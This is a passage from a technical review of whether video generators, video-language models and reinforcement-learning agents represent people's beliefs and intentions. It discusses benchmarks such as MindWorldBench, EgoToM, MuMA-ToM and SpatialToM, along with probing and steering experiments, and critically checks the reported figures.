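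High visual quality doesn't guarantee that the people in a generated video behave appropriately. Veo 3.1 had the highest intention accuracy despite tying for the lowest visual quality, while LTX-2.3 scored well on both visual quality and plausibility but had the lowest intention accuracy.

For each pair, the researchers defined two candidate actions in advance. A generator that chose between them at random would score 50%, or less if it sometimes showed neither. Only Veo 3.1 scored above 50%.

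The pairs are more informative because a generator that always showed the same action, whatever the prompt, would never get both prompts right, and random choice would do so in at most 25% of pairs. Veo 3.1 got both right in 54.2% of pairs, Wan 2.6 in 51.1% and Kling V3 in 50.0%, compared with 8.3% for LTX-2.3. So for at least three models, what a character does depends on the mental state in the prompt.

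Wan 2.6 got both prompts right in 51.1% of pairs but only 39.0% of all prompts right, which is impossible if both figures come from the same clips. The pair results must come from a different set, perhaps only clips that show one of the two actions, but Li and colleagues do not say. Random choice would still get both prompts right in only a quarter of such pairs, so the conclusion about the three models holds.

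Another breakdown is harder to reconcile with Veo 3.1's 59.5%. It gives the percentage of clips in which both the action and the scene were right. The three highest models are Kling, Wan 2.2 and Seedance, with Seedance at 29.4%, so Veo can be no higher than that. Only the action was right in a further 8.9% of Veo's clips, so it would have shown the intended action in at most 38.3%. Either this breakdown also covers different clips or one of the figures is wrong, so the size of Veo's lead is uncertain.

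### Characters who know too much

Li and colleagues report that characters often act on the true state of the scene instead of on their own beliefs, and call this pattern "omniscient bias". In the kitchen example, the woman would walk straight to the table, where the cup is, even though she thinks it is beside the kettle.

A generator might learn this because people in most footage know where things are, so showing them going to the right place is usually correct. The picture also shows the cup on the table, and a few words in the prompt have to override it.

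But Li and colleagues don't report how often this happens, and the results for Veo 3.1 don't suggest that it explains most of that model's errors. Veo's intention accuracy was 58.3% for beliefs, 58.6% for perception and 61.6% for desires. A strong omniscient bias should have produced a larger gap between beliefs and desires, because a character can want tea rather than coffee without being mistaken about anything.

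Researchers could use the pairs to measure the bias directly. They would compare how often a character goes to the real place when it believes otherwise with how often it goes to the wrong place when it knows the truth. If the rates are 40% and 10%, the generator has a 30-point bias towards the facts. If both are 25%, it makes just as many errors overall but has no such bias.

A generator can also change the scene to fit the character's belief. The woman correctly reaches beside the kettle, but the cup appears in her hand even though the picture showed it on the table. Li and colleagues' measure of world-state maintenance is useful here because the clip would pass if scored on intention accuracy alone.

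### How much of the work the words do

*MindWorldBench* measures whether a generator can turn a belief stated in the prompt into behaviour. Even a perfect score would not show that the generator can infer beliefs from video. A robot watching a person through its camera would need to make that inference, because no prompt would tell it what the person believes.

The text encoder, the network that turns the prompt into numbers for the generator, may do much of the inference about where the character will look. Written language contains plenty of evidence that people look for things where they believe those things are. The generator might also use a cruder rule, such as moving the character towards whichever place the prompt mentions. The prompt pairs cannot rule this out, because the wording changes along with the belief. A better control would mention both places in both prompts, or describe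 what the woman saw and leave her belief unstated.

Commercial services may also have a language model rewrite each prompt before the video model receives it. *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (Wiedemer, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Veo service used in its experiments does this. The Google DeepMind researchers think the solution probably came from the language model for some tasks, such as Sudoku. But they found that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not reliably solve some of their key tasks, including mazes, from the picture alone.

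A prompt rewriter could turn "she thinks the cup is beside the kettle" into "she walks to the kettle", restoring the action that Li and colleagues deliberately left out. For models that allow it, running the same prompts with the rewriter off would show how much it affects the results.

In *From Evaluation to Enhancement*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to work out what should happen in a clip and spell it out in the prompt. This raised scores on symbolic puzzles by about 10 to 18%, but on social tasks by only about 4 to 6%. Some of the social prompts, such as one telling a man to dispose of an empty bottle, already stated the action, so the model had little to add. The small gain therefore doesn't show that generators already handle social situations well without help.

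For *WorldReasonBench*, Wu, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave video generators a picture and a short prompt, with or without a hint about what should change. They then had a model answer questions about each clip and checked the answers. Hints raised Sora 2's accuracy from 35.1% to 45.4% and that of open-source models by 10 to 15 points. These figures cover physics, logic and other subjects as well as people, but they show that written guidance can supply much of what a generator fails to infer without it.

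Showing the woman acting on a stated false belief is still a useful ability. The generator has to connect the sentence to the picture, move her to the right place and leave the cup where it is. If another system inferred her belief, the generator could help predict what she would do. But the result comes from models trained on both text and video, so it provides little evidence about whether V-JEPA 2 or another model trained without text represents beliefs.

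### Missing actions and model judges

A clip counts as a failure on intention accuracy if the character does nothing relevant. The clips last only five to eight seconds, and some generators may tend to show people standing still or moving slowly. LTX-2.3 may often have failed to show a relevant action, so its score of 11.9% is weak evidence that it misrepresents mental states. This problem makes low scores hard to interpret, but it cannot explain Veo's high score.

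Using a model as judge adds another source of error. Li and colleagues found that Gemini agreed with the majority view of ten human experts on intention accuracy for 92 of 100 clips. Average intention accuracy across the 11 models was about 29%, so if the 100 clips were typical, a judge that always answered "no" would have agreed with the experts about 71% of the time. Gemini did much better than that. Errors in 8% of clips could not produce a gap as large as the one between 11.9% and 59.5%, but they could change the order of models that are only a few points apart.

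Judges are least reliable when two clips are similar in quality. Wu and colleagues' judge agreed with people on 89.1% of comparisons where people saw a large difference between the clips, but on only 47.5% where they saw a small one. The judge in *MindWorldBench* has an easier task, since it mainly needs to recognise which of two actions a character takes. In *SVBench*, the judge must decide whether behaviour makes social sense, which leaves more room for disagreement.

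### Newer generators

Wu and colleagues report results for Seedance 2.0, which is newer than the Seedance model in *MindWorldBench*. Some of their prompts are just a question about what the people in a picture will do next, with no belief, goal or action stated. In one, a man notices that a woman's wallet has fallen, and the generator has to show what happens.

On the human-centred part of the benchmark, Sora 2 scored 44.7 out of 100, Seedance 2.0 scored 35.9 and a faster version of Veo 3.1 scored 35.1. The score measures accuracy on questions about the clip, with extra weight for those about the order and causes of events. Kling's clips received the highest quality rating for these prompts, 87.2, but scored only 32.5 on this measure.

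This is closer to inferring what people will do from what is visible, and the best model scored less than half the maximum. But the category doesn't test only the inference of intentions, because it includes scenes such as a barista preparing coffee and a swimmer in mid-race, where reproducing the usual sequence of movements may be enough.

The most recent generators have been tested mainly on skills other than depicting how people behave. *Video models are in-context learners* (Hochlehnert, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini Omni 1.1 and Seedance 2.5 on tasks such as estimating depth, solving mazes and simulating a rolling ball. Adding worked examples to the prompt reduced errors on most tasks, but none of the tasks concerned beliefs or social behaviour. As of early December 2026, there appear to be no published results for either model on *SVBench* or *MindWorldBench*.

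Their study points to a way of testing for beliefs without stating them in the prompt. Some generators can now continue an existing video, so researchers could film the events in the kitchen and have the generator produce the ending. In one version, the flatmate would move the cup while the woman is out of the room, and in the other, the woman would watch the cup being moved before she leaves. Both clips would end with the same shot of her coming back in, and the prompt would contain only an instruction to continue the video.

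Researchers could also avoid missing actions by measuring to which of several endings a model assigns the highest probability. Hochlehnert and colleagues used this method with the open-weight model Wan 2.1, which identified the correct camera position out of three with 99.49% accuracy. In the kitchen scene, the endings would show the woman walking to the kettle or to the table. Every trial would give an answer without needing a judge.

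A model that relies on the cup's real position should favour the table in both versions. A model that predicts people will return to where they last put something should favour the kettle in both. Only a model that accounts for what she saw should favour the kettle when she missed the move and the table when she watched it.

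## Video-language models and questions about beliefs

After watching the film of the moved cup, a video-language model can answer questions in words, such as where the woman will look for her cup when she comes back. She wants the cup whether or not she saw it moved, so a question about her goal has the same answer in both cases. To answer the question about her belief, an observer must keep separate records of where the cup is and where she last saw it, and update the second only when she is watching. Children usually learn to separate people's beliefs from reality around age four, as Li, Veerabadran and colleagues note in *EgoToM* (2025).

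### Keeping track of a hidden object

The flatmate might put the cup in a cupboard instead. An observer that lost track of the cup there could not tell that the woman is mistaken. In *Tracking Is Not Permanence* (October 2026), Xie and Alanwar tested whether V-JEPA 2 keeps track of objects it can no longer see.

They rendered scenes in which a ball moves across a patterned background and then either carries on or vanishes. The two versions differ only in the strip where the ball travels. The researchers removed that strip from the encoder's input from that moment on, and the predictor filled in its features. They then compared the prediction ẑ with the encoder's features for the two complete versions:

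e = ( ‖ẑ − z_absent‖₁ − ‖ẑ − z_present‖₁ ) / ‖z_present − z_absent‖₁

A positive e means that the prediction is closer to the version with the ball. For the middle of three model sizes, e was positive in 92% of 60 scenes when the ball had just disappeared from view, and in none 0.27 seconds later. The other two sizes also stopped favouring the version with the ball within about 0.3 seconds. When the ball had stopped moving, e was positive more often, but still in only 13 to 41% of scenes on average, depending on model size. Copying the last visible features would have given 97 to 98%.

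The encoder kept information about the hidden ball that the model's own predictions barely used. When a box closed over the ball, a linear probe on the encoder's features could tell what was inside with 91 to 100% accuracy for the next 3.5 seconds. The same kind of probe found the ball in the predictor's output in only 2% of scenes after half a second, and in none after that.

The result depends partly on the test, which left most of the picture visible, so the predictor could fill the gap from its surroundings. When Xie and Alanwar also hid 90% of the remaining context, as in V-JEPA 2's original training, the middle-sized model kept predicting the ball for 1.1 seconds, although the other two still stopped almost at once. The weakness is also easy to correct with more training. After 3,000 steps on rendered boxes, the predictor placed the ball in the box in every test scene, and in 85 to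 97% of scenes with natural video as the background. However, it often kept predicting a hidden ball even when later frames showed that the ball was gone, so it had learned something closer to a fixed rule than a memory.

Nvidia's Cosmos-Predict1, which predicts video as a sequence of discrete codes, had a related problem. After about two seconds, it showed memory of a ball in a box in 87% of scenes where the box stayed still, but in only 23% of scenes where the box had moved.

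A model could therefore fail a false-belief test in which someone carries the cup away in a bag just because it lost track of the cup. Researchers testing these models should keep the cup in view, or first check that the model can track it inside the bag.

### Goals and beliefs of a camera wearer

*EgoToM* contains about 1,000 multiple-choice questions on first-person videos from Ego4D. Each question concerns the camera wearer's goal, belief or next actions at a particular moment. The beliefs are about objects or the progress of a task, and the model has to take earlier events into account to infer them. For example, someone who has already checked a mower's oil tank is unlikely to believe the oil is low.

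GPT-4 Turbo wrote the questions from people's written narrations of the videos. It based the correct answers on what the wearer did next, and the wrong ones on the narration up to that moment. Li and colleagues removed questions that language models could answer without any information about the video, then checked the rest by hand.

| Question | Chance | People | Best models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 33% | nearly 90% | over 80% |
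| Belief | 25% | 70% | about 50% |
| Next actions | 25% | 77% | about 50% |

Questions about beliefs look much harder than questions about goals, partly because of how they were written. The wrong answers to belief and action questions all fit the wearer's true goal, so recognising that goal doesn't rule any of them out. A model that recognises that someone is baking bread can reject the wrong goals, but it still has to work out whether the baker thinks the dough is ready.

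*EgoToM* takes its correct answers about belief from GPT-4 Turbo's explanations of the camera wearers' later actions, not from asking the wearers what they believed. It is not a false-belief test, because these beliefs need not differ from the facts, and a model that tracked only the real state of the task could answer many of the questions.

The best scores on beliefs and actions came from language models that read the narrations instead of watching the videos. Video was more useful when the models received only the final moment. In one clip, for example, the narration left out that the wearer was reaching for scissors. Longer extracts helped the text models more than the video models, partly because the video models received the same number of frames however long the extract was.

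### Two people with their own goals

In *MuMA-ToM*, Shi, Ye and colleagues (2025) added a second person to the scenes. Their benchmark has 900 questions about 225 simulated household scenes, each presented partly in video and partly in text. In one, Jessica directs Kevin to a bedroom cabinet to find a magazine, but it isn't there. She was hindering him if she knew that, but she may have been trying to help if she falsely believed the magazine was there.

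Because the same events fit several explanations, each question states some of the mental states and asks for another. There are three possible answers.

| Percentage correct | Belief | Helping or hindering | Belief about the other's goal | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98.9 | 94.4 | 87.1 | 93.5 |
| Llava 1.6 34B | 93.6 | 37.2 | 27.5 | 52.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 78.9 | 43.9 | 46.9 | 56.4 |
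| LIMP | 93.4 | 67.7 | 68.7 | 76.6 |

Llava scored 93.6% on belief questions but near chance on the other two types, which makes the high score less impressive. Shi and colleagues found that models could answer most belief questions that described someone as helping, but consistently struggled when the person was hindering. A model can answer many of the questions about helping correctly by taking what people say at face value.

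LIMP, the researchers' own system, adds inverse planning to existing models. Gemini 1.5 Pro lists the actions in the video, and GPT-4o combines them with the text. For each hypothesis H about a person's beliefs and goals, GPT-4o then estimates how likely each of that person's actions aₜ and remarks uₜ would be:

P(H | events) ∝ P(H) × Πₜ p(aₜ | earlier events, H) × Πₜ p(uₜ | earlier events, H)

Suppose Jessica's directions have probability 0.6 if she knows the cabinet is empty and wants to hinder Kevin, but 0.05 if she knows it is empty and wants to help. Her directions then multiply by 12 the odds that she wants to hinder him rather than help.

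Without the inverse-planning step, LIMP scored 55.3%. GPT-4o alone scored 53.2% even with a correct list of the actions, so poor vision was not its main problem. Shi and colleagues explain that a language model can generate a lie for someone with a given goal more easily than it can recognise a lie and infer the goal. LIMP therefore uses the model to reason from goals to behaviour. The 21-point gain came from better use of what GPT-4o had already learned, without further training on video.

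### What another agent can see and know

The models in *MuMA-ToM* date from 2024. *SpatialToM* (Yin, Hong and colleagues, November 2026) tested much newer ones on 1,172 questions about simulated homes. The model sees through one agent's camera and has to work out what a second agent can see, knows or will do. For example, if the first agent has seen four books and the second has seen only two, a request for "the book on the table" has to refer to one that the second agent has seen.

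| Task (percentage correct) | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which object the other agent can see | 82.2 | 75.3 | 53.4 | 58.9 |
| What it has seen, and in what order | 41.6 | 60.9 | 35.5 | 26.4 |
| What its search reveals about its beliefs | 87.8 | 96.3 | 81.7 | 52.4 |
| What it knows after an object moves | 42.9 | 22.9 | 20.0 | 10.0 |
| Average of all 14 tasks | 65.0 | 61.8 | 47.2 | 36.6 |

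The tasks have different numbers of possible answers, so the scores are easier to compare across models than across tasks. Even so, Astra scored far higher on inferring beliefs from a search (96.3%) than on updating beliefs (22.9%). In the updating task, the other agent may see an object arrive somewhere without being able to tell which of several identical objects it is. The correct answer is then that the agent is uncertain. When Gemini kept written notes on each agent's information, its score on this task rose from 42.9% to 71.4%, but Astra's fell slightly.

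Yin and colleagues also replaced the videos with text records of where objects started and where the agents stood, looked and acted. On a set of 280 questions, Astra's average rose from 61.1% to 87.1%. Much of Astra's difficulty therefore came from extracting the layout and events from video. But the records also included things the observer could not see, so Astra received more information as well as a different format.

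Astra still handled uncertainty poorly when given the full records. Its score on the task about moved objects rose only from 25% to 45%. In nine of the 14 questions where the other agent should have been uncertain, the model attributed a definite belief to that agent. On another task, which asked what object the agent was referring to, the model answered "unsure" all 20 times, although half of the questions had a definite answer.

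Perception remains a weak point in related work. In *Beyond the Cartesian Illusion*, Zhou and Kong (2026) had models predict where one person thinks another is standing. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly identified which way the first person was facing in only about 60% of cases, and a mistake about direction can lead to further mistakes about what that person sees.

A model may also answer questions about another agent's beliefs correctly but fail to use those answers when planning. In one constructed case from a small planning study by Yin and colleagues, two agents each had to collect an object without communicating, so one of them, the observer, needed to avoid the cabinet its partner would choose. When asked, GPT-6 correctly predicted the partner's choice in both versions of the scene. But its plan sent the observer to the same cabinet in both versions, and in one of them that was the cabinet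 the partner would choose.

### Changing belief information inside a model

In *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) looked for belief information inside two video-language models, LLaVA-Next-Video and Qwen2-VL, rather than only testing their answers to questions. They then altered the models' internal activity to test whether the models use this information. Few studies have done this with video models.

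The GridToM dataset has 1,296 pairs of videos and texts. Each video shows two agents moving around a small grid with three rooms, seen from above. The stories come in matched versions that differ in whether an open door lets the main agent see a change or a closed door blocks its view. The dataset also records what each agent could perceive, so the researchers could separate the all-knowing viewpoint from the agent's own.

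The researchers gave the models a story and a statement about the agent's belief, and recorded the output of every attention head (each layer has several, working in parallel). They then trained a linear probe on each head's output to tell correct statements from incorrect ones. The probes could do this for many heads from the middle layers onward, but not for heads in the early layers.

They then shifted the heads whose probes had worked best:

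h′ = h + α σ θ

Here h is a head's output, θ is the direction found by the probe, σ is how much the output normally varies in that direction, and α sets the strength of the shift. The next table gives the scores on questions about what the main agent believes. "Both" is the percentage of matched pairs in which the model got both versions right.

| Model and input | Agent saw the change (%) | Agent missed it (%) | Both (%) |
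|---|---|---|---|
| People, video and text | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.8 |
| GPT-4o, video and text | 6.2 | 100.0 | 6.2 |
| LLaVA-Next-Video, video and text | 53.2 | 42.8 | 0.8 |
| The same, after the shift | 63.8 | 51.6 | 22.0 |
| Qwen2-VL, video and text | 26.6 | 97.0 | 23.6 |
| The same, after the shift | 60.4 | 97.4 | 31.2 |
| People, video only | 84.6 | 99.8 | 84.6 |
| LLaVA-Next-Video, video only | 50.8 | 48.2 | 0.4 |
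| The same, after the shift | 54.4 | 51.2 | 16.4 |

GPT-4o would have looked perfect on a test with only false beliefs. Its 6.2% score on the other version suggests that it had learned a standard answer to this kind of story and gave it whether or not the door was open.

The shift may have done little more than stop LLaVA from giving the same answer to both versions of a story. With video alone, LLaVA got both versions right 16.4% of the time, up from 0.4%, but answering each by coin toss would get both right 25% of the time. Its average accuracy on single stories rose only from 49.5% to 52.8%.

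The results with video and text are stronger. LLaVA's average accuracy rose from 48.0% to 57.7%, and Qwen2-VL's from 61.8% to 78.9%. Random changes to the answers would not explain these gains. But Qwen2-VL's figures cannot all come from the same pairs. If it was right on 60.4% of one version and 97.4% of the other, it must have got both right in at least 57.8% of pairs, not the reported 31.2%. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, although the separate scores still suggest an improvement.

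Shifting the model's activity towards the agent's viewpoint helped more than shifting it towards the all-knowing one, which suggests that the direction has something to do with perspective. But the probe learned to separate correct statements from incorrect ones rather than one belief from another. A more direct test would use a story in which the agent missed the change, and shift the activity from "missed it" to "saw it". The model's answer about what the agent believes should then switch from the old place to the new one, while its answer about where the object really is should stay the same.

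### Giving a model an explicit mental state

Researchers can also require a system to write down what people believe before it predicts their actions. In *Mental World Modeling*, Fei and Zhao (2026) did this with MENTIS, a program that runs on an existing language model. It lists the physical facts of a scene and the mental states of the people in it, then works out what one person can perceive. For each of six possible actions, it predicts the physical and mental consequences and scores how well the action fits, then picks the action with the highest score.

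The table shows F1 scores averaged over eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. F1 is a measure of accuracy that penalizes both missed and false answers.

| Method | F1 (%) |
|---|---|
| Direct answer | 63.3 |
| Reasoning before answering | 74.6 |
| MENTIS | 87.9 |
| MENTIS without the mental part | 75.8 |
| MENTIS without the physical part | 71.4 |
| People | 98.5 |

Removing the mental part lowered the program's score by 12.1 points, to roughly the level of ordinary reasoning. Fei and Zhao's conclusion that an explicit mental state is necessary for predicting human decisions is too strong, because the comparison removes information from a program designed to use it. A model that reasons freely can still consider what people believe without recording it separately. The results do show that writing beliefs down helps, especially in scenes that depend on relationships between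 people, where GPT-5.6 Sol scored 26.4 points higher than when it answered directly.

These results provide little evidence about video, because only 28 of the 448 scenes were videos. Another 320 were text and 100 used images. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the videos rose from 64.8% to 90.9%, a difference of about seven clips. The program also turns every scene into written facts before it considers anyone's beliefs, so the language model handles the remaining steps using text.

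### Separating language from video

The language part of a video-language model can learn from text how people act on mistaken beliefs, as can a video generator's text encoder. *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) includes a false-belief test in which GPT-5, given only text, assigned a probability of about 100% to the container that matched the person's belief. The pattern was similar when the test used images. A video-language model could therefore pass the kitchen test by recognising the events on screen and applying what it had learned from text.

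A correct answer may not reflect a general understanding of minds, either. *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (2026) compared the model's inferences about people in two settings, one involving containers and the other films. Its inferences about beliefs in one setting predicted those in the other fairly well (a correlation of 0.78), but the same was not true of its other inferences about mental states.

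The success of video-language models is therefore weak evidence that predicting video teaches a model about beliefs. These models may also fail because they misread the video or receive too few frames, so their failures are only weak evidence against it. In GridToM, the models saw only seven of about 40 frames. *Modeling the Mental World for Embodied AI*, a 2026 review, classes V-JEPA 2 and Genie as models of the physical world that do not cover mental states. That fairly describes what their designers set out to model, but it doesn't show what the networks have learned.

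An easy first comparison would test one video-language model on two forms of the same story. In one condition, the model would watch the film. In the other, it would read a transcript that lists only the events visible in the film, without mentioning what anyone sees or believes. Unlike the records in *SpatialToM*, this transcript would contain no extra information. If the model answered much better from the transcript, its main obstacle would be perception.

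To find out where the knowledge of beliefs comes from, researchers would have to vary the training itself. They could train four versions of one network, with the same amount of video in each:

| | No language training | Language training |
|---|---|---|
| Video without people or animals | A | B |
| Video of people | C | D |

The footage of people should contain no speech, subtitles or captions. Because A and C could not answer questions, all four versions would predict the ending of the kitchen film, and each would pass only if it predicted correctly both when the move was seen and when it was unseen. The difference C − A would measure what a model learns from video of people without language, and D − B would measure what that video adds when language is available.

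Suppose A passes 5% of pairs, B 60%, C 8% and D 75%. Video of people would then add three points without language and 15 points with it, which would suggest that the video mainly helps a model apply what it has learned from text. If C reached 50%, most of C's ability would have to come from watching people. Researchers would still need to vary the rooms, objects and routes to rule out a rule such as "people return to the last place they looked".

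All four versions should also take a test like Xie and Alanwar's. If C lost track of the cup as soon as someone put it away, a low score would more likely reflect poor memory for objects than a poor grasp of beliefs.

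## What models learn from interaction data

Interaction data record what an agent observed and the action it took at each moment, such as the buttons a player pressed or the commands sent to a robot arm. A network that learns from video of people has to infer their actions from the images. Sometimes the learner is one of the agents in the scene, and its own actions change what the others do.

A model can learn things by acting that it can't learn by watching. Suppose a model learns from a million clips of parties in which waiters mostly offer drinks to people who have signalled that they want one. It would expect people to accept when they are offered a drink. A robot that offered drinks to guests at random would soon find that many refuse. Because its offers don't depend on what the guests want, their responses show the effect of the offer itself, separate from the wish that usually prompts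 it.

### Three agents and three landmarks

Matiisen, Labash and colleagues (2018), in *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?*, carried out an early direct test of whether agents that learn together represent one another's goals. Three simulated agents move around a flat area with three landmarks. They have to cover all the landmarks, one each, without colliding. They learn by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a reward, and at each step the reward is

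r = −Σᵢ minⱼ dᵢⱼ − c

where dᵢⱼ measures how far agent j is from landmark i, and c counts the collisions. (Matiisen and colleagues print the formula without the first minus sign, but that version would reward agents for staying away from the landmarks.) If two agents head for the same landmark, another stays uncovered and the reward suffers, so each agent benefits from anticipating where the others will go.

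Each agent's network receives 14 numbers, which give the agent's own position and velocity and the positions of the landmarks and the other two agents relative to it. Two hidden layers of 128 units turn these numbers into an action. The network has no memory, and its input leaves out the other agents' velocities, so it has only their current positions to go on.

After 100,000 training episodes, the researchers recorded 4,000 more, each 25 steps long. For every step, they trained a linear probe to predict, from one agent's hidden layer, which landmark each agent would be covering at the end of the episode. On the first hidden layer, the probe predicted the other agents' landmarks correctly 50 to 70% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. It beat chance even at the first step, and its accuracy rose during the episode. Probes on the 14 raw input numbers and on the second hidden layer were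 less accurate.

The first layer computes everything from those 14 numbers, so it cannot contain new information. It must have put the information into a form that a linear probe can read, but this form may have more to do with geometry than with goals. An agent often ends up at the landmark nearest to it, and finding that landmark requires comparing distances, which a linear probe cannot calculate from coordinates. A probe would therefore do better on a hidden layer that encoded "that agent is close to landmark 2" than on the raw numbers, even if the layer did not encode "that agent is heading for landmark 2".

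A probe trained on the distances between agents and landmarks would have been a better baseline. The most informative episodes would be those where an agent passes over the nearest landmark because another agent is about to take it. The researchers also didn't alter the hidden layer to test whether that changed an agent's choice, so the result supports only the first of the four claims, that a probe can decode the goal.

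### Partners with fixed habits

The 50 to 70% figure comes from agents whose order was shuffled in every training episode. Under the standard method, without shuffling, each agent developed a favourite landmark. In one run, the third agent took landmark 3 in 99% of the episodes in which the group covered all three landmarks, so a probe could predict its destination almost perfectly by always giving the same answer.

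Matiisen and colleagues tested how these agents coped with unfamiliar partners by pairing each with two "Sheldon" agents, each of which always goes straight to its own fixed landmark, leaving one for the trained agent to cover. The table shows how often all three landmarks were covered in that run. When the trained agents played with their usual partners, they covered all three in 48% of episodes.

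| Landmark left free | Agent 1 (%) | Agent 2 (%) | Agent 3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark 1 | 65 | 28 | 5 |
| Landmark 2 | 42 | 75 | 2 |
| Landmark 3 | 3 | 2 | 78 |

Each agent did well when its favourite landmark was free and almost always failed when only its least favourite was. The pattern was similar in every run. The partner went straight to its landmark, so ambiguous behaviour is unlikely to explain the failures. During training, the agents had settled on a division of the landmarks that worked as long as everyone kept to it. Their goals were very easy to read with a probe, but they were not flexible partners.

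The shuffled agents, which produced the 50 to 70% result, did not show the same failure, since they succeeded about as often with Sheldon partners as with each other. Shuffling meant an agent could not assume that the partner in a given input position would always go to the same place, so it had more reason to respond to what its partners were doing. Matiisen and colleagues still describe the improvement as partial and recommend training with a much wider range of partners. Variety alone may not be enough, because training each agent with several versions of its partners improved results with familiar partners but did not fix the problem with new ones.

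Later work suggests that agents also need a reason to keep track of a partner. Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, trained agents with a memory to play the cooking game Overcooked. The agents encoded a partner's working speed much more clearly when they could decide which task the partner did. Speed is an ability, but the same may hold for goals, and a model trained only on video never has to make decisions based on what someone wants.

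### Hidden subgoals in recorded behaviour

Networks can also learn about goals from recorded behaviour without taking part in it. The December 2025 study by Kobayashi and colleagues used records of simulated agents that had to visit coloured squares in a set order. One of its two settings was a 7-by-7 grid with eight coloured squares and four walls. Each subgoal was a fixed pair of colours, and each task was a chain of three subgoals. The records contained what the agents observed and did, but no tasks, subgoals or rewards.

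A six-layer transformer learned to minimise

error = Σₜ [ −ln p(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ) − λ ln p(oₜ₊₁ | o₁, …, oₜ) ]

where oₜ is the observation at step t and aₜ is the action. Both terms are cross-entropy errors, the first for the agent's action and the second, weighted by λ, for the next observation. For the grid, λ was at most 0.01 in the listed training settings, so the network learned mainly by predicting actions. The researchers found that a certain amount of observation prediction helped, but the result says more about models that predict actions than about models that predict video.

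The researchers then trained linear probes to identify the current subgoal from the network's internal activity. Accuracy was about 30% in the early layers and rose to about 50% roughly halfway through the network. Chance is about 25%, because the four subgoals appear equally often in the list of tasks. The probes also became more confident in the correct subgoal as the agent's movements provided more evidence, as Bayes' rule would require.

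Even an ideal observer would often have to guess an agent's new subgoal when the agent has only just set off towards it, so a score of 50% may be better than it sounds. Calculating an ideal observer's score on the same records would show how much of the available evidence the network used.

#### Making the network pursue a subgoal

Kobayashi and colleagues also tested whether changing the internal activity would change what the network did. For each subgoal, they trained a small matrix U that alters the activity e between two layers:

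e ← e + Ue

The researchers kept the original network frozen and trained the matrices using the true subgoal labels. Then, as the network acted, they switched on the matrices in the order that a new task required. In the grid, the new tasks had six subgoals instead of three, and none of the transitions between them had occurred in the training tasks. The network completed these tasks with a high success rate, whereas without the matrices it would have succeeded about once in a million attempts.

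The matrices worked best in the middle of the network, although probes could still read the subgoal from later layers. This may be because the later layers turn a subgoal into the next step, so a change there comes too late to affect the whole route.

However, a matrix trained with labels might add something that the network had not learned by itself. A second experiment reduced this concern because it used no labels. Another network, which the researchers call a metacontroller, was trained to produce similar matrices from short codes to improve the frozen network's action predictions. In records of a simulated four-legged robot, the codes changed almost exactly when the robot's subgoal did. The metacontroller had access to the whole record during this training, including the future, so this doesn't show that it could detect a change of goal as it happened.

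The researchers collected the codes that were active when the robot reached a particular colour, and used them in new layouts, sometimes when the robot was already heading elsewhere. The robot then reached the chosen colour in 36% of attempts, up from 23%. For a transition between two colours that never occurred in training, the success rate rose from 10% to 24%. Both increases are modest, but the codes came from other layouts and a noisy sampling process.

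One comparison suggests that the original prediction training produced the structure that the codes rely on. When both networks were trained together instead of freezing the first, the codes mostly stopped matching the subgoals. For the four-legged robot, even a network that had already learned to predict actions lost this match once its weights were allowed to change.

#### Whose goal is it?

This is better evidence than a probe alone, because the network's actions depended on the information. A reinforcement-learning algorithm that chose among the codes instead of single movements also learned tasks on which ordinary reinforcement learning failed.

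Each record contains only one agent, with its own observations and actions, so the records never show another agent from the outside. The network learns to predict what the recorded agent does next. When researchers let the network act, it takes that agent's place, so activating "go to blue" makes the network itself go to blue.

An observer has to represent another agent's goal as belonging to that agent, keep it separate from its own goals, and use it to predict the other agent's movements rather than to choose its own. For example, a robot that recognises that a woman wants her cup should not adopt getting the cup as its own goal. Researchers could extend the experiment by putting two agents with different subgoals on the grid and having one network predict both. They would then shift the activity that encodes the first agent's subgoal and check whether only that agent's predicted route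 changes.

### Forecasts of road users

Traffic data records how real people move toward their destinations. Self-driving systems use forecasting models that take the recent tracks of cars, cyclists and pedestrians, along with map and traffic light data, and predict where each road user will go. These models don't process video, because another system has already found the road users and measured their movements.

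Taş and Wagner (2024), in *Words in Motion*, examined three such models, Wayformer, RedMotion and HPTR. They trained linear probes to identify four properties from the models' features:

- **Speed.** Low is below 25 km/h, moderate is 25 to 50 km/h, and high is above that. Reversing is a separate class.
- **Acceleration.** The road user is speeding up, slowing down or keeping a constant speed.
- **Direction.** The road user is turning left, turning right, going straight or standing still. A total turn of less than 15 degrees counts as straight.
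- **Type.** The road user is, for example, a pedestrian or a vehicle.

The probes could decode all four. For example, probes on RedMotion identified the speed class with 94.5% accuracy on the Waymo dataset and 75.3% on Argoverse 2, when the model received 1.1 seconds of past movement. Always answering "low" would have been right about 62% and 53% of the time, because low speeds are common.

To test whether the forecasts depended on these properties, Taş and Wagner compared the features of slow and fast road users and found the main direction v in which they differed. They refined it with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks features down into a small number of active components. They then added it to the model's features while it made a forecast:

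h′ = h + τv

where h is the original features and τ sets the strength of the shift. The forecast speed changed almost in proportion. A τ of −50 reduced it by about 50%, and across changes of up to 50% either way, the correlation between τ and the change in speed was 0.993. The forecasts also continued to fit the surroundings. In one example, the model predicted that a car would turn right, and when the researchers raised its speed, the predicted route changed to another that followed the lanes.

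The shift can also reduce a model's errors without further training. Taş and Wagner altered the Waymo test data so that road users travelled at about half their real speed during the forecast period. RedMotion's average distance error fell from 3.27 without a shift to 1.17 with a τ of −50.

#### Intentions or movements?

These experiments show convincingly that the forecasts depend on the features that encode speed, but speed is not the same as intention. Two cars can approach a junction at the same speed and in the same direction when one driver plans to turn and the other plans to go straight. All the motion classes come from physical thresholds and appear to describe the road user's recent movement, which is part of the model's input.

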